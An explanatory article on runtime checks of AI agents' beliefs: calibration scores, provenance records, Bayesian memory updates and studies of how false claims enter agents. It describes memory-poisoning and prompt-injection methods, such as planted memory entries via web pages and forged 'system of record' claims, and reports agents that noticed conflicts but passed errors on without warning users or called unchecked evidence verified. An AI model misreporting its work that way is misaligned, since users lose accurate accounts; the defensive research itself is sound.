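# Epistemic immune systems in AI agents: runtime checks on the calibration and provenance of beliefs

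## What is an epistemic immune system in an AI agent?

An epistemic immune system is a set of checks that run while an AI agent works and govern what it comes to believe, how confidently, and from which source. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief. Just as a body has to take in food and air without succumbing to the germs they carry, an agent has to take in web pages, files and messages without adopting every falsehood in them. No standard product or algorithm has this name. Researchers and engineers have built the parts separately, mostly in 2025 and 2026, in work on agent memory, belief updating, models' internal activations and errors that different models share.

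### Agents, beliefs and the belief store

An agent is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and usually keeps a memory between steps or sessions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook account, in which an agent acts on its environment to realise goals "conditional on its beliefs about the environment".

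Whether software can have beliefs is disputed, and some philosophers deny that AI systems hold justified beliefs in the way people do. Marchal and colleagues leave that question open and study what the systems do and how they affect people and other agents. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on the norms that an AI should follow in weighing sources and evidence, similarly argues that a system that expresses calibrated uncertainty and lays out its reasoning serves shared inquiry better, "whatever we conclude about its inner life". Here, a belief is a claim that the agent stores or acts on as true, with a stated or implied degree of confidence. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness. The belief store is the part of the agent's memory that holds these claims, their confidence levels and, in some designs, their sources.

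Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has a simple version of such a store. It writes notes for itself about build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences, and according to Anthropic it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session. The model reads these notes as context, but nothing compels it to act on them. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic advises using a hook, a separate mechanism that runs before the agent uses a tool. Similarly, the model may ignore a written reminder to be careful with web sources, whereas a check on its beliefs in the surrounding software runs every time.

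Suppose a coding assistant has worked for some weeks on an online shop's software. Its notes include the claim that the project uses PostgreSQL, a common database program. While looking up an error message, the assistant reads on a web page that the project has moved to MySQL, another database program with a somewhat different query language. The page may be right, but it may also describe a plan the team dropped or another project with a similar name, or someone may have planted it. The assistant's new code will fail if it ignores a real move, and it will start to rewrite working code if it believes a page that is wrong.

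### Why rereading one's own notes is risky

A person who gets one false answer from a chatbot can check it before using it, but a long-running agent is the main reader of its own output. Each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post that VentureBeat quoted, so Anthropic's engineers have a coding agent leave files for the next session. The next session gets the conclusion, often without the evidence. For example, a note that the project uses PostgreSQL looks the same whether the agent read it in a configuration file or guessed it from the style of a query, and later sessions build on it either way.

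Small error rates add up when a piece of work depends on many notes. If it depends on twenty, each with a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

Information also gets lost within a single long session. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent can replace it with a summary and continue from there, a step called compaction. A developer writing at slhck.info (2026) used Claude Code's compaction often at first but came to find it too opaque, because on returning to a session the developer could not easily see what the summary had kept or discarded. Such a summary can turn a tentative guess into a flat statement. This is one form of laundering, in which a weakly supported claim gains undeserved trust by passing through a trusted tool, summary or memory.

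Agent builders have begun to treat memory as something that needs upkeep. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Lance Martin, lists independent verification and repairable memory among the things long-running agents need besides a capable model. Anthropic has a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

### Calibration

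Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated agent holds at 80% confidence, about 80% are true, and the same goes for every other level. Two scores are in common use. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all claims, where *p* is the agent's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that puts 50% on everything gets 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated over groups of claims with similar confidence. It is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its share of true claims, with each group weighted by its size.

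Take ten notes from the coding assistant's store. It holds five of them at 90% and five at 60%.

| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 (0.8) | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 (0.4) | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The squared errors sum to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The assistant is overconfident in both groups.

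If the assistant instead holds all ten notes at 60% confidence, the ECE drops to 0, because six of the ten are true and confidence matches accuracy. But the Brier score worsens to 0.24, because the assistant no longer distinguishes its more reliable notes from its less reliable ones. With groups like these, the Brier score splits exactly into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating true claims from false ones, and a term that depends only on the overall share of true claims. For the original store, that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. An agent can have a perfect ECE while knowing very little, because the ECE measures only miscalibration.

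Ten claims are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. If an agent were perfectly calibrated at 60%, two or fewer claims in a batch of five would turn out true about 32% of the time by chance. Both scores describe a collection of claims, so a good score over a hundred notes does not show whether the one about PostgreSQL is correct. Somebody also has to find out which claims are true before either score can be computed.

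### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which earlier claims or documents the agent derived it from. For the PostgreSQL note, it might be a file name, a date and the session in which the assistant read the file. If the assistant later concludes that the backup script should call pg_dump, PostgreSQL's own backup tool, the record for that conclusion points back to the note.

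A full record gives a reason for the assistant's confidence. If the assistant reports "90%, from the project's configuration file" instead of just "90%", the basis for the number can be inspected. When a source turns out to be bad, the record's links also identify everything that depends on it. The record doesn't prove that a belief is true, since the file may have been out of date when the assistant read it. Marchal and colleagues treat technical provenance systems as a support for trust in AI agents, alongside competence, openness to being shown wrong, and good epistemic conduct.

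### Two uses of the phrase

Engineers and critics have used the phrase "epistemic immune system" to mean nearly opposite things. For engineers, it is a design requirement for a machine that reads everything, including forum threads and advertising, without believing everything. Such a machine would need explicit provenance for each claim, including who made it, in what setting and with what incentive. It would also need to give poor sources low trust by default, seek confirmation of important claims from independent sources or tools, and withstand people who plant text to steer it.

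The critical use comes from *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025), where the phrase names a set of practices that protect a belief from revision whatever the facts are. The belief is that AI systems have no morally relevant properties, and the practices appear in how people respond when these systems report on their own inner states. People accept a model's word about history or law but not about experience. They take a model's denial of feelings at face value but explain away an affirmation as a product of training. When the model's behaviour begins to count as evidence, they object that it is only silicon and software. They also find a separate objection to each new kind of evidence, whether behaviour, testimony, architecture or internal activations. Petruzella grants that each of these moves may be reasonable by itself; the problem is that together they leave no evidence that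 could count against the belief.

Petruzella distinguishes an epistemic immune system, in the critical sense, from ordinary scepticism by how each responds to inquiry. A legitimate sceptic, however demanding, welcomes the question of what would count as evidence and changes position when that evidence arrives. An epistemic immune system produces new objections as people answer the old ones.

A defence against false claims can also protect a false claim that the agent already believes, and this danger for the engineering project doesn't depend on Petruzella's view of the debate about AI minds. Suppose the shop has in fact moved to MySQL. The assistant dismisses the web page because the open web is unreliable, dismisses a developer's message because someone might have forged it, and attributes a failed connection to the old database to a network fault. Each decision is defensible, but the assistant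 still holds a false belief, which now has a record of withstanding three challenges. One precaution that follows directly from Petruzella's distinction is for the designers to state in advance what evidence would overturn the entry, such as a MySQL driver in the current configuration file or a reply from the live server, and for the system to change the entry when that evidence appears.

### What the immune analogy supplies

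People applied the immune system analogy to human minds long before they applied it to AI agents. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) traces it from the Extropians, a futurist movement whose motto in 1988 was "vaccine for future shock", through memetics, which treats ideas as things that spread and compete, to a newer field called cognitive immunology. These traditions share the view that judging claims one at a time is not enough, and that a person also needs some awareness of how a whole framework influences them. The forum post *Information Hygiene* gives the analogy in its simplest form, which is that minds under a constant stream of ideas need something like the body's ability to tell self from non-self and mount targeted responses.

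Stephanie Forrest and colleagues used ideas from immunology in the 1990s to detect intruders in computer systems. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI agents in a design with six layers, L0 to L5. L0 is hardware that proves the agent's identity, which the paper compares to the integrity of DNA. L1 corresponds to skin and consists of barriers that act before the model starts reasoning, such as cleaning the input and running tools in an isolated environment. L2 corresponds to innate immunity, the body's fast general response, and relies on fixed rules, known attack signatures and deterministic verifiers. L3 corresponds to adaptive immunity and creates a new countermeasure, a "vaccine", when it meets an unfamiliar attack. L4 audits interactions between agents. L5 corresponds to immune memory and spreads successful vaccines to other agents.

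A vaccine in this design may be a rule, a permission list or a change to the model's own workings. One such change is a steering vector, a set of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activations to push them away from harmful reasoning. When a vaccine matches something, it can pass, block or quarantine it, or raise an alert. In the database example, quarantine would keep the MySQL claim apart from the assistant's working beliefs until there is better evidence.

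The analogy also covers the harm a defence can do, as when the body attacks its own tissue in autoimmune disease. Shen and colleagues define an Autoimmunity Rate as the share of benign actions that a vaccine blocks, and they would test each candidate on a set of harmless behaviour before deployment. They give 1% to 5% as the typical range for the tolerance threshold. A vaccine that blocked 6 of 200 benign actions would have a rate of 3%, so it would pass a 5% threshold but not a 1% threshold. For beliefs, the corresponding figure would be the share of true claims that the checks reject.

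Shen and colleagues present all of this as a conceptual framework and have not run large-scale experiments on the Autoimmunity Rate, response times or how long attacks take to evade a vaccine. They focus mainly on attacks, in particular hijacked goals, poisoned memories and malicious tools, which are a different kind of problem from an honest mistake about a database. One of their health measures, the Cognitive Consistency Score, is the fraction of reasoning steps that are logically consistent with the agent's declared goal, so an assistant that writes flawless PostgreSQL code for a project that runs on MySQL could score 100%.

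### Where the analogy breaks

An immune cell can recognise many invaders by their chemistry, because bacteria carry molecules that the body's own cells do not make. An agent cannot recognise a false claim just by inspecting its wording. "The project uses MySQL" is true of one project and false of another, depending on the database server each one uses.

Origin is a poor substitute for the missing mark, because the assistant's own guess about PostgreSQL counts as self even if it is false, and the page from the open web counts as foreign even if it is true. A mistaken note is more like cancer, which grows from the body's own cells, than like an infection. This exposes a weakness in Shen and colleagues' design, which adds to its stock of benign behaviour as the agent operates. If the agent has spent weeks working from a false premise, the test could classify a vaccine that interrupts this work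 as causing an autoimmune reaction and reject it.

Signature matching can therefore catch a known trick, such as hidden instructions in a web page, but judging an ordinary factual claim requires evidence about the world. If a second language model does the judging, it may make the same mistake as the agent.

### From claim to revision

Stripped of the biology, the process has five steps:

1. The agent meets a claim. The coding assistant reads that the project has moved to MySQL.
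2. The system attaches a source label. This one records the page's address, the date, and the fact that the page lies outside the project's own files.
3. The system checks confidence against support. A single unverified page that conflicts with an existing note cannot justify 90%.
4. The system decides on admission, which is the entry of a claim into the belief store. It may admit the claim, reject it, or hold it while the assistant looks for something better, such as the current configuration file.
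5. The system revises the store when new evidence comes in. If the configuration file names MySQL, the assistant retracts the PostgreSQL note and follows the provenance links to whatever depended on it, including the advice to call pg_dump.

The assistant should check the old note as carefully as the new page. The note also has a source, a date and some degree of support, and the assistant may have saved it before any checks were in place. If the system checks only incoming claims, it favors whichever claim it stored first, even if that claim has no better support.

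## How do false or overconfident beliefs get into a running agent?

The coding assistant's note that the shop uses PostgreSQL could be false because a web page misled the assistant, because it took another model's guess for a finding, or because a summary dropped the word "probably". The mistake could also come from an earlier session, or someone could have inserted it deliberately. Researchers have measured all of these routes, mostly in 2026 and mostly by planting errors. Their figures are therefore much better evidence of how readily an agent accepts a false claim than of how often it encounters one.

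### False claims from tools and web pages

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, introduced errors into what three tools returned to 14 models: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran the agent's code. When a plausible error appeared in a tool's output, it ended up in the agent's final answer in an average of 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the second model and 35.5% for code.

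Some of this is reasonable, since people give agents tools to get information the agents lack. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, which counts only questions the model got right without the tool in at least two of three tries. It was still 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the second model and 33.5% for code. Without search, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit. In a smaller test, four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the plausible false search results.

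Agents adopted invented names and implausible values in 36.9% of search cases, but they adopted answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in only 12.6%. They seem to be better at noticing that an answer doesn't fit the question than that it is made up.

Agents often noticed the problem and passed the error on anyway. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning was visible mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false code result, and they usually wrote down the correct value. Across search and code, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained an adopted error.

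An agent that does longer research has more chances to catch a false claim, but it doesn't reliably catch it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search repeatedly and then write a report. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusions the researchers had prepared when no material was planted, but 54.7% did when the sources included one misleading document. The rate barely changed when the researchers added up to four more such documents or changed the document's rank in the search results. It was 40.5% when the false material was there from the start and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final write-up, with little research left to contradict it. Documents in the style of a scientific paper misled the agents most often (61.0%), and social media posts least often (37.5%).

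Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents that were misled by it. They could recognise the falsehood when asked about the document alone, but they didn't apply the same scrutiny during a long task.

More capable models are not reliably better at rejecting a tool's errors. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items by the links between them. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and those with stronger language models did so more completely. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that persistent false feedback can leave an agent worse off than no feedback.

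### Laundering through a trusted interface

False beliefs can come from an outside source, such as a web page. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) instead discuss claims that gain credibility without any new evidence. Their argument is about the design of agent software and includes no measurements.

One account describes a claim's warrant, or support, as the observations behind it and the valid rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly warranted claim goes into a tool, model or other interface and the system treats the output as strongly warranted, even though crossing the interface added no new observation or validated rule.

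Suppose the coding assistant has a tool called "database expert", which is really another language model. When the assistant sends it a question about which database the shop uses, it returns "PostgreSQL", a guess based on the style of a query. The software files this reply as a tool result, next to readings from the live server, so the guess is recorded as if it were a finding.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a certain job and knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion was true, but his reasons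 for it had nothing to do with what made it true. If the shop does use PostgreSQL, the assistant is in Smith's position, because it holds a true belief with an official-looking source but no one has looked at the server. Agent software that files every tool result as an observation routinely produces this gap between reasons and facts, whereas Gettier's cases depend on a coincidence.

The paper's central result, the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, assumes that the software treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts any tool's result as an observation, and lets model-written claims influence how firmly the agent may assert something. Suppose one model sends a claim to a tool that contains a second model, and the second model writes a comment on it. The software counts the comment as an observation and uses it to raise the status of the original claim. The agent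 has in effect treated model-generated text as outside evidence. A better second model doesn't fix this, because it still produces text without observing anything.

Romanchuk and Bondar would avoid this circularity by labeling tools according to what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, including every language model, produce claims that should never count as observations.

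The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it gives second opinions too little weight. Say the database expert answers "PostgreSQL" for 90% of the projects that use it and for 30% of those that don't. If the assistant is initially 50% confident that a project uses PostgreSQL, that answer should raise its confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The answer is weaker evidence than a reading from the server, and it would add nothing if the expert were only repeating a guess that the assistant had already made from the same query. The labels also don't protect against wrong results from an observer or a computation, and Yang and colleagues found that agents accept those too.

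Their experiments partly test whether agents trust content more because it comes from a tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from a code tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. This fits the laundering argument, although the two set-ups also differed in what the agent could do. The source made little difference for search results and document summaries, so agents don't trust tools more for every kind of content.

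Even a tool that contains no language model can make an unchecked claim look verified. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task that required agents to reconcile peaks in a person's heart rate with location data and a log of symptoms. One available tool compared only the times. Gemini 3 Flash ran it, got a positive result and presented the evidence as verified, although nothing had tested whether the locations made sense.

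### Hedges that disappear when notes are compressed

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, handle uncertain remarks when they condense conversations into stored notes. In the scenario, someone mentions in passing that Alice has become an administrator, though she actually has view-only access. Later, an agent that controls access to a system consults its memory to decide whether to grant Alice's requests.

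Both products turned the tentative remark into a flat statement in every test, while a control system that stored each message word for word never did. Kwon also tried four different models for writing mem0's notes, and each removed the hedge from at least four of five differently worded remarks.

Kwon then put the claim directly into the agent's prompt in different wordings, to find out what the agent was responding to.

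| How the false claim was worded | Share of requests wrongly granted, five models |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 on all |
| Attributed to a user ("a user states") | 0.47 on one, 0.79–0.81 on the others |
| Attributed to the "system of record" (forged) | 0.81 on all |
| "Probably" | 0.00–0.40 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00–0.40 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00–0.01 |

The mix of requests in the test determines the 0.81 figure, which means the agent granted everything the false clearance would allow. Naming the source made almost no difference. Expressing doubt made a large difference, except with the word "reportedly", which four of the five models treated just like a flat statement. When Kwon reversed the test by planting a false claim that an administrator was only a viewer, the three models tested refused legitimate requests, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the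 result.

A false belief can arise without an attacker. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the correction came up in the same session, both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the agent granted no requests it should have refused. When the correction came up somewhere the memory system could not see, the notes still presented the old remark as fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

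Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident statement reduced wrong decisions on some models and had no effect on others. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped nearly all the errors, but it also made the agents pass every request to a human when the memory was correct. Two other changes worked better. Telling the note-writing model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and giving the agent a reliable staff directory to compare with its memory brought them to zero. The first change doesn't help if someone writes a confident lie, and the second works only if the directory is right.

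These scenarios were small and constructed, with 16 decisions per product in each version of the outdated-role test. The five main models were not the newest. The consistency across products is strong evidence that compression removes hedges, but how often this happens in deployed agents is unknown.

### Notes from earlier sessions and other agents

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents decide what to write down. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a user makes a questionable claim in a first chat. The system then wipes the conversation and opens a new chat with three neutral questions, so only the agent's notes can carry the claim over. In one task, the user says people should never throw belongings away, but catalogue and keep everything. The agent recorded this as the user's preferred method and later recommended it in a decluttering guide for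 the user's clients.

Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as agents saving claims they would have relied on anyway. Comparing runs of the same task removes some of these differences, and the gap was still 28.4 percentage points.

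The notes also changed the claims. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. The user's wording also affected whether a claim was saved. One framework saved 23% of claims that users presented as personal opinions, but 74% of the same claims when they were worded as notes to remember.

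Newer models relied on the claim much less often. With the same framework, GPT-5.5 did so in 70.8% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. But saving a claim raised the rate among the latest models from 16.8% to 40.8%, a larger proportional increase than among their predecessors. The latest models reject more bad claims during the conversation, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the claims they save.

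Agents that work in groups also treat each other's messages as evidence. In one experiment in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to combine what each knew to work out a fact, and one of them lied. Of the agents that had only the true testimony after the first round, 82.87% had picked up the false testimony by the second, compared with 38.31% of agents that started with only the false testimony and picked up the true one. This gap may be partly due to the liar having the key role in the group, while the truthful witness had a secondary one.

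### Deliberate memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting a false entry in an agent's memory so that it affects what the agent does later. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" as item ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An attacker can plant the entry without access to the memory itself, by controlling a document or web page that the agent will read.

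*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies planted memory entries that have no effect until a later conversation makes them relevant. Each entry is a made-up fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish about where to send files. The attack works only if the assistant saves the entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

The models differed most at the first step, saving the attacker's entries to memory. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the entries meant to influence its conversation, Kimi K2.6 saved 95.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the entries meant to influence actions, such as the use of tools, Claude saved 6.5% and GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%. Once an entry was in memory, the system retrieved it for at least 90% of related requests on every model but for no more than 18% of unrelated ones. After retrieval on a related request,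 the models acted as the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of the tests involving actions.

That last range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier step. Across all three steps, 41% to 74% of attacks on conversation and 3% to 66% of attacks on actions succeeded when the later request was related. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of attacks, retrieved 94% of those and acted on 60% of the ones it retrieved, so just under 4% succeeded overall. When the later request was unrelated, no more than 5% of attacks succeeded.

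The delay makes such attacks hard to catch. A check on the first session would find only a document and a harmless-looking note about the user, and a check on the later session would find only an assistant following a saved preference. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a detector limited to one turn cannot observe both the saving of the note and its later use. The damage can also persist after the entry is removed. In an experiment they describe, agents learned new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful originals restored little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all.

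### Incidents outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant entries in real assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) found links that open an AI assistant with a ready-made prompt to remember the company as a source worth recommending. Some of these links sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Search Engine Journal reports more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft reports that the attempts varied in effectiveness, so the count is weak evidence of how many assistants changed their recommendations or how many users acted on them.

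Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack on live products, where it planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked these cases from attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the results show that deployed assistants have this weakness but don't measure how often the attack succeeds in general.

Search results can mislead an agent even when nobody has tampered with them. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers to health questions with and without Google Search. In most of the cases reviewed by hand, the agent became more likely to endorse risky treatments after searching, often because it had found anecdotal blogs or similar pages.

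### Errors that leave a trace and errors that do not

Some of these errors show up in the agent's own records. A note may have no source, or may present a claim as certain when it was only likely in the original message. A system can flag either problem without knowing which database the shop uses. The four versions of the PostgreSQL note below are all false, and the agent holds each with 90% confidence.

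| Source given in the note | What happened | What the record reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant guessed | The source is missing |
| An earlier session | The session's log reads "probably PostgreSQL" | Confidence rose without new evidence |
| "Database expert" tool | A second model guessed | The source is a generator, if the system labels its tools |
| Configuration file, with date | The file was right, and the team later moved to MySQL | Nothing wrong |

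Only evidence from outside the record, such as a query to the live server, can expose the error in the last note, which has a good source, a date and a level of confidence that was fair on the day the assistant wrote it. An old date might prompt another look, but most old notes about a project are still true. Outside evidence is also needed to expose a convincing false document, which the agent can cite accurately and in full, or a plain lie. Lin and colleagues cite work in which simple false statements passed a content filter because nothing about their form was suspicious.

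Whether an error can be detected later depends partly on which records the system keeps. The jump from "probably" to 90% is visible only while the original session log exists. If the memory system deletes the log after writing the summary, the second note in the table looks as sound as the fourth. Keeping the agent's reasoning also helps, because Yang and colleagues found doubts there that rarely reached the final answer.

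A trace such as a missing source doesn't prove that a claim is false. Many true notes have no source, and a system that discarded them all would lose much of what the agent knows. A forger can also supply the missing source, and in Kwon's tests a forged "system of record" worked as well as a bare statement. Methods that extend low trust in a source to everything derived from it can limit the damage from a doubtful source, but they don't help when a reliable source is wrong.

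## How can belief updates be checked for calibration while the agent runs?

When the coding assistant reads on a web page that the shop has moved to MySQL, it must decide how much to lower its confidence that the shop uses PostgreSQL. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an exact answer once the assistant has an estimate of the page's reliability. That estimate may be wrong, and so may the assistant's initial confidence. Some checks test for such errors by examining how the agent's beliefs change and whether they are consistent with each other, while others compare its beliefs with the truth once it is known for some claims.

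### Weighing a claim by its source

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies Nous, an experimental agent memory that applies Bayes' rule to each new claim. For every attribute of a person or thing, Nous stores possible values with a probability for each. Its entry for the shop's database might be 90% PostgreSQL and 10% MySQL.

Each observation has a reliability *r*, which is the chance that the source reports the true value. Nous multiplies the probability of the reported value by *r* and the probability of every other value by (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of possible values, then scales the results to add up to 1. If MySQL starts at 0.1 and PostgreSQL at 0.9, and a page with a reliability of 0.6 reports MySQL, then MySQL gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and PostgreSQL gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The new probability of MySQL is 0.06/0.42, or 14%.

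| Reliability of the report | Probability of MySQL afterwards (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 92% |

When there are two possible values, a source with a reliability of 0.5 does no better than chance, so its report changes nothing. Below 0.5, the rule treats the report as evidence for the opposite value, which makes more sense for a source that usually lies than for a careless web page. To make the system ignore a source, a designer has to set its reliability to 1/*n* rather than 0, where *n* is the number of possible values.

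Nous also calculates a surprise score for each observation, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the reported value beforehand. A report of MySQL scores 3.3 bits and a report of PostgreSQL 0.15 bits. A high score means the report conflicts with the store, whichever is right. Nous logs the probabilities before and after each update, along with the surprise, the time and the supporting text. Several of the checks below could run on such a log.

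The rule assumes that reports are independent. Each page with a reliability of 0.6 multiplies the odds of MySQL by 1.5, so six such pages raise its probability from 10% to 56%. If all six copied the same mistaken announcement, the assistant has changed its mind because of one weak source.

### When the weighting pays off

Singh switched off the Bayesian update to test whether it improves an agent's answers. On 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, a version that kept only the latest value did as well as the full system. It scored 72.5 against the full system's 69.6 when a language model judged the answers, and 36.3 against 36.8 on a stricter measure of word overlap.

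Most facts in these conversations come up only once or change cleanly, so the latest value is usually right. Nous also gave every observation the same reliability, 0.99. At that setting, a single mention makes a value the most probable one even if its prior probability was just over 1%, so the update is almost equivalent to keeping the latest value.

Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, with "maybe" lowering it and "confirmed" raising it. The test used 60 made-up scenarios in five groups, in which an attribute changes over time and some statements about it are false. In four groups, the confident statements tended to be true. In the fifth, Singh reversed this by hedging the true value and stating a false one without a hedge.

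| Method | Accuracy (%), confident statements mostly true | Accuracy (%), confidence inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability-weighted update | 100 | 0 |
| Language model reading every statement | 90 | 17 |
| Latest value | 67 | 42 |
| Most frequent value | 46 | 50 |

The scores of 100 and 0 both arise because the update always follows the reliability figure. Because Singh wrote the scenarios so that wording tracked truth in four of the five groups, the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well wording tracks truth in real conversations. An attacker can also choose the wording, and in Singh's tests confidently phrased falsehoods received an average reliability of 0.96. Even with honest speakers, reliability has to be estimated before any summary is made, because the memory products Kwon tested removed the hedges that the estimate relies on.

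### Checks that need no answers

An agent often cannot find out whether a claim is true until much later, if at all, but some faults show up in how its confidence changes. Suppose the assistant is 60% confident that the database is PostgreSQL and is about to open the configuration file. It estimates a 60% chance that the file will raise its confidence to 96% and a 40% chance that the file will lower it to 6%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.60, which equals its current confidence. If the average were 70%, the assistant would already have reason to be 70% confident and should update before opening the file.

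Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value equals its present value. A rational agent's beliefs will move, but the agent cannot predict the direction on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that requires no correct answers. They record a model's confidence in many claims before and after it reasons about them, then fit the line

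Δ*b* = β₁ × *b* + β₀ + error,

where *b* is the earlier confidence and Δ*b* is the change. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that claims the model already favoured tend to gain confidence and claims it doubted tend to lose it, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. At a score of 0.1, a claim held at 90% gains 8 percentage points more per step, on average, than a claim held at 10%.

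The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, value-laden questions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When a single model reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for value questions. An instruction to think critically made little difference, with scores averaging 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but those estimates were much noisier.

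Entrenchment was associated with poorer forecasts. When the score was near zero, the models' Brier scores were slightly better than those from answering 50% every time, but when it was around 0.04, they were worse. He et al. did not find the same link for paper decisions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a study of small models on trick questions, similarly reports that a larger reasoning budget can raise a model's confidence without a matching rise in correctness.

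The reported Martingale Scores depend on GPT-4o's ratings of the confidence expressed at each step. If GPT-4o rated arguments as firmer just because they were longer, it would have inflated the scores, while purely random rating errors would have lowered them. The slope also misses a bias that affects all claims equally. If an agent adds five points to everything it believes, its Martingale Score is 0 and the bias shows up only in the intercept β₀. The experiments tested models reasoning about information they already had, so they don't show how an agent responds to new evidence from its tools.

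Another type of check tests whether beliefs held at the same time are consistent. If the assistant is 90% confident that the shop uses PostgreSQL, and 80% confident that the backup script works if the shop uses PostgreSQL, it should be 72% confident that the shop uses PostgreSQL and the script works. If it answers 60%, at least one of these estimates is wrong, and the check can detect this without any knowledge of the shop.

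Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such rules on models' forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit available from betting against the model. For example, a forecaster that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60% would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. One rule is a form of the martingale property. It requires a model's confidence in a claim to equal the average of its confidence after each possible answer to a second question, weighted by the chance of that answer.

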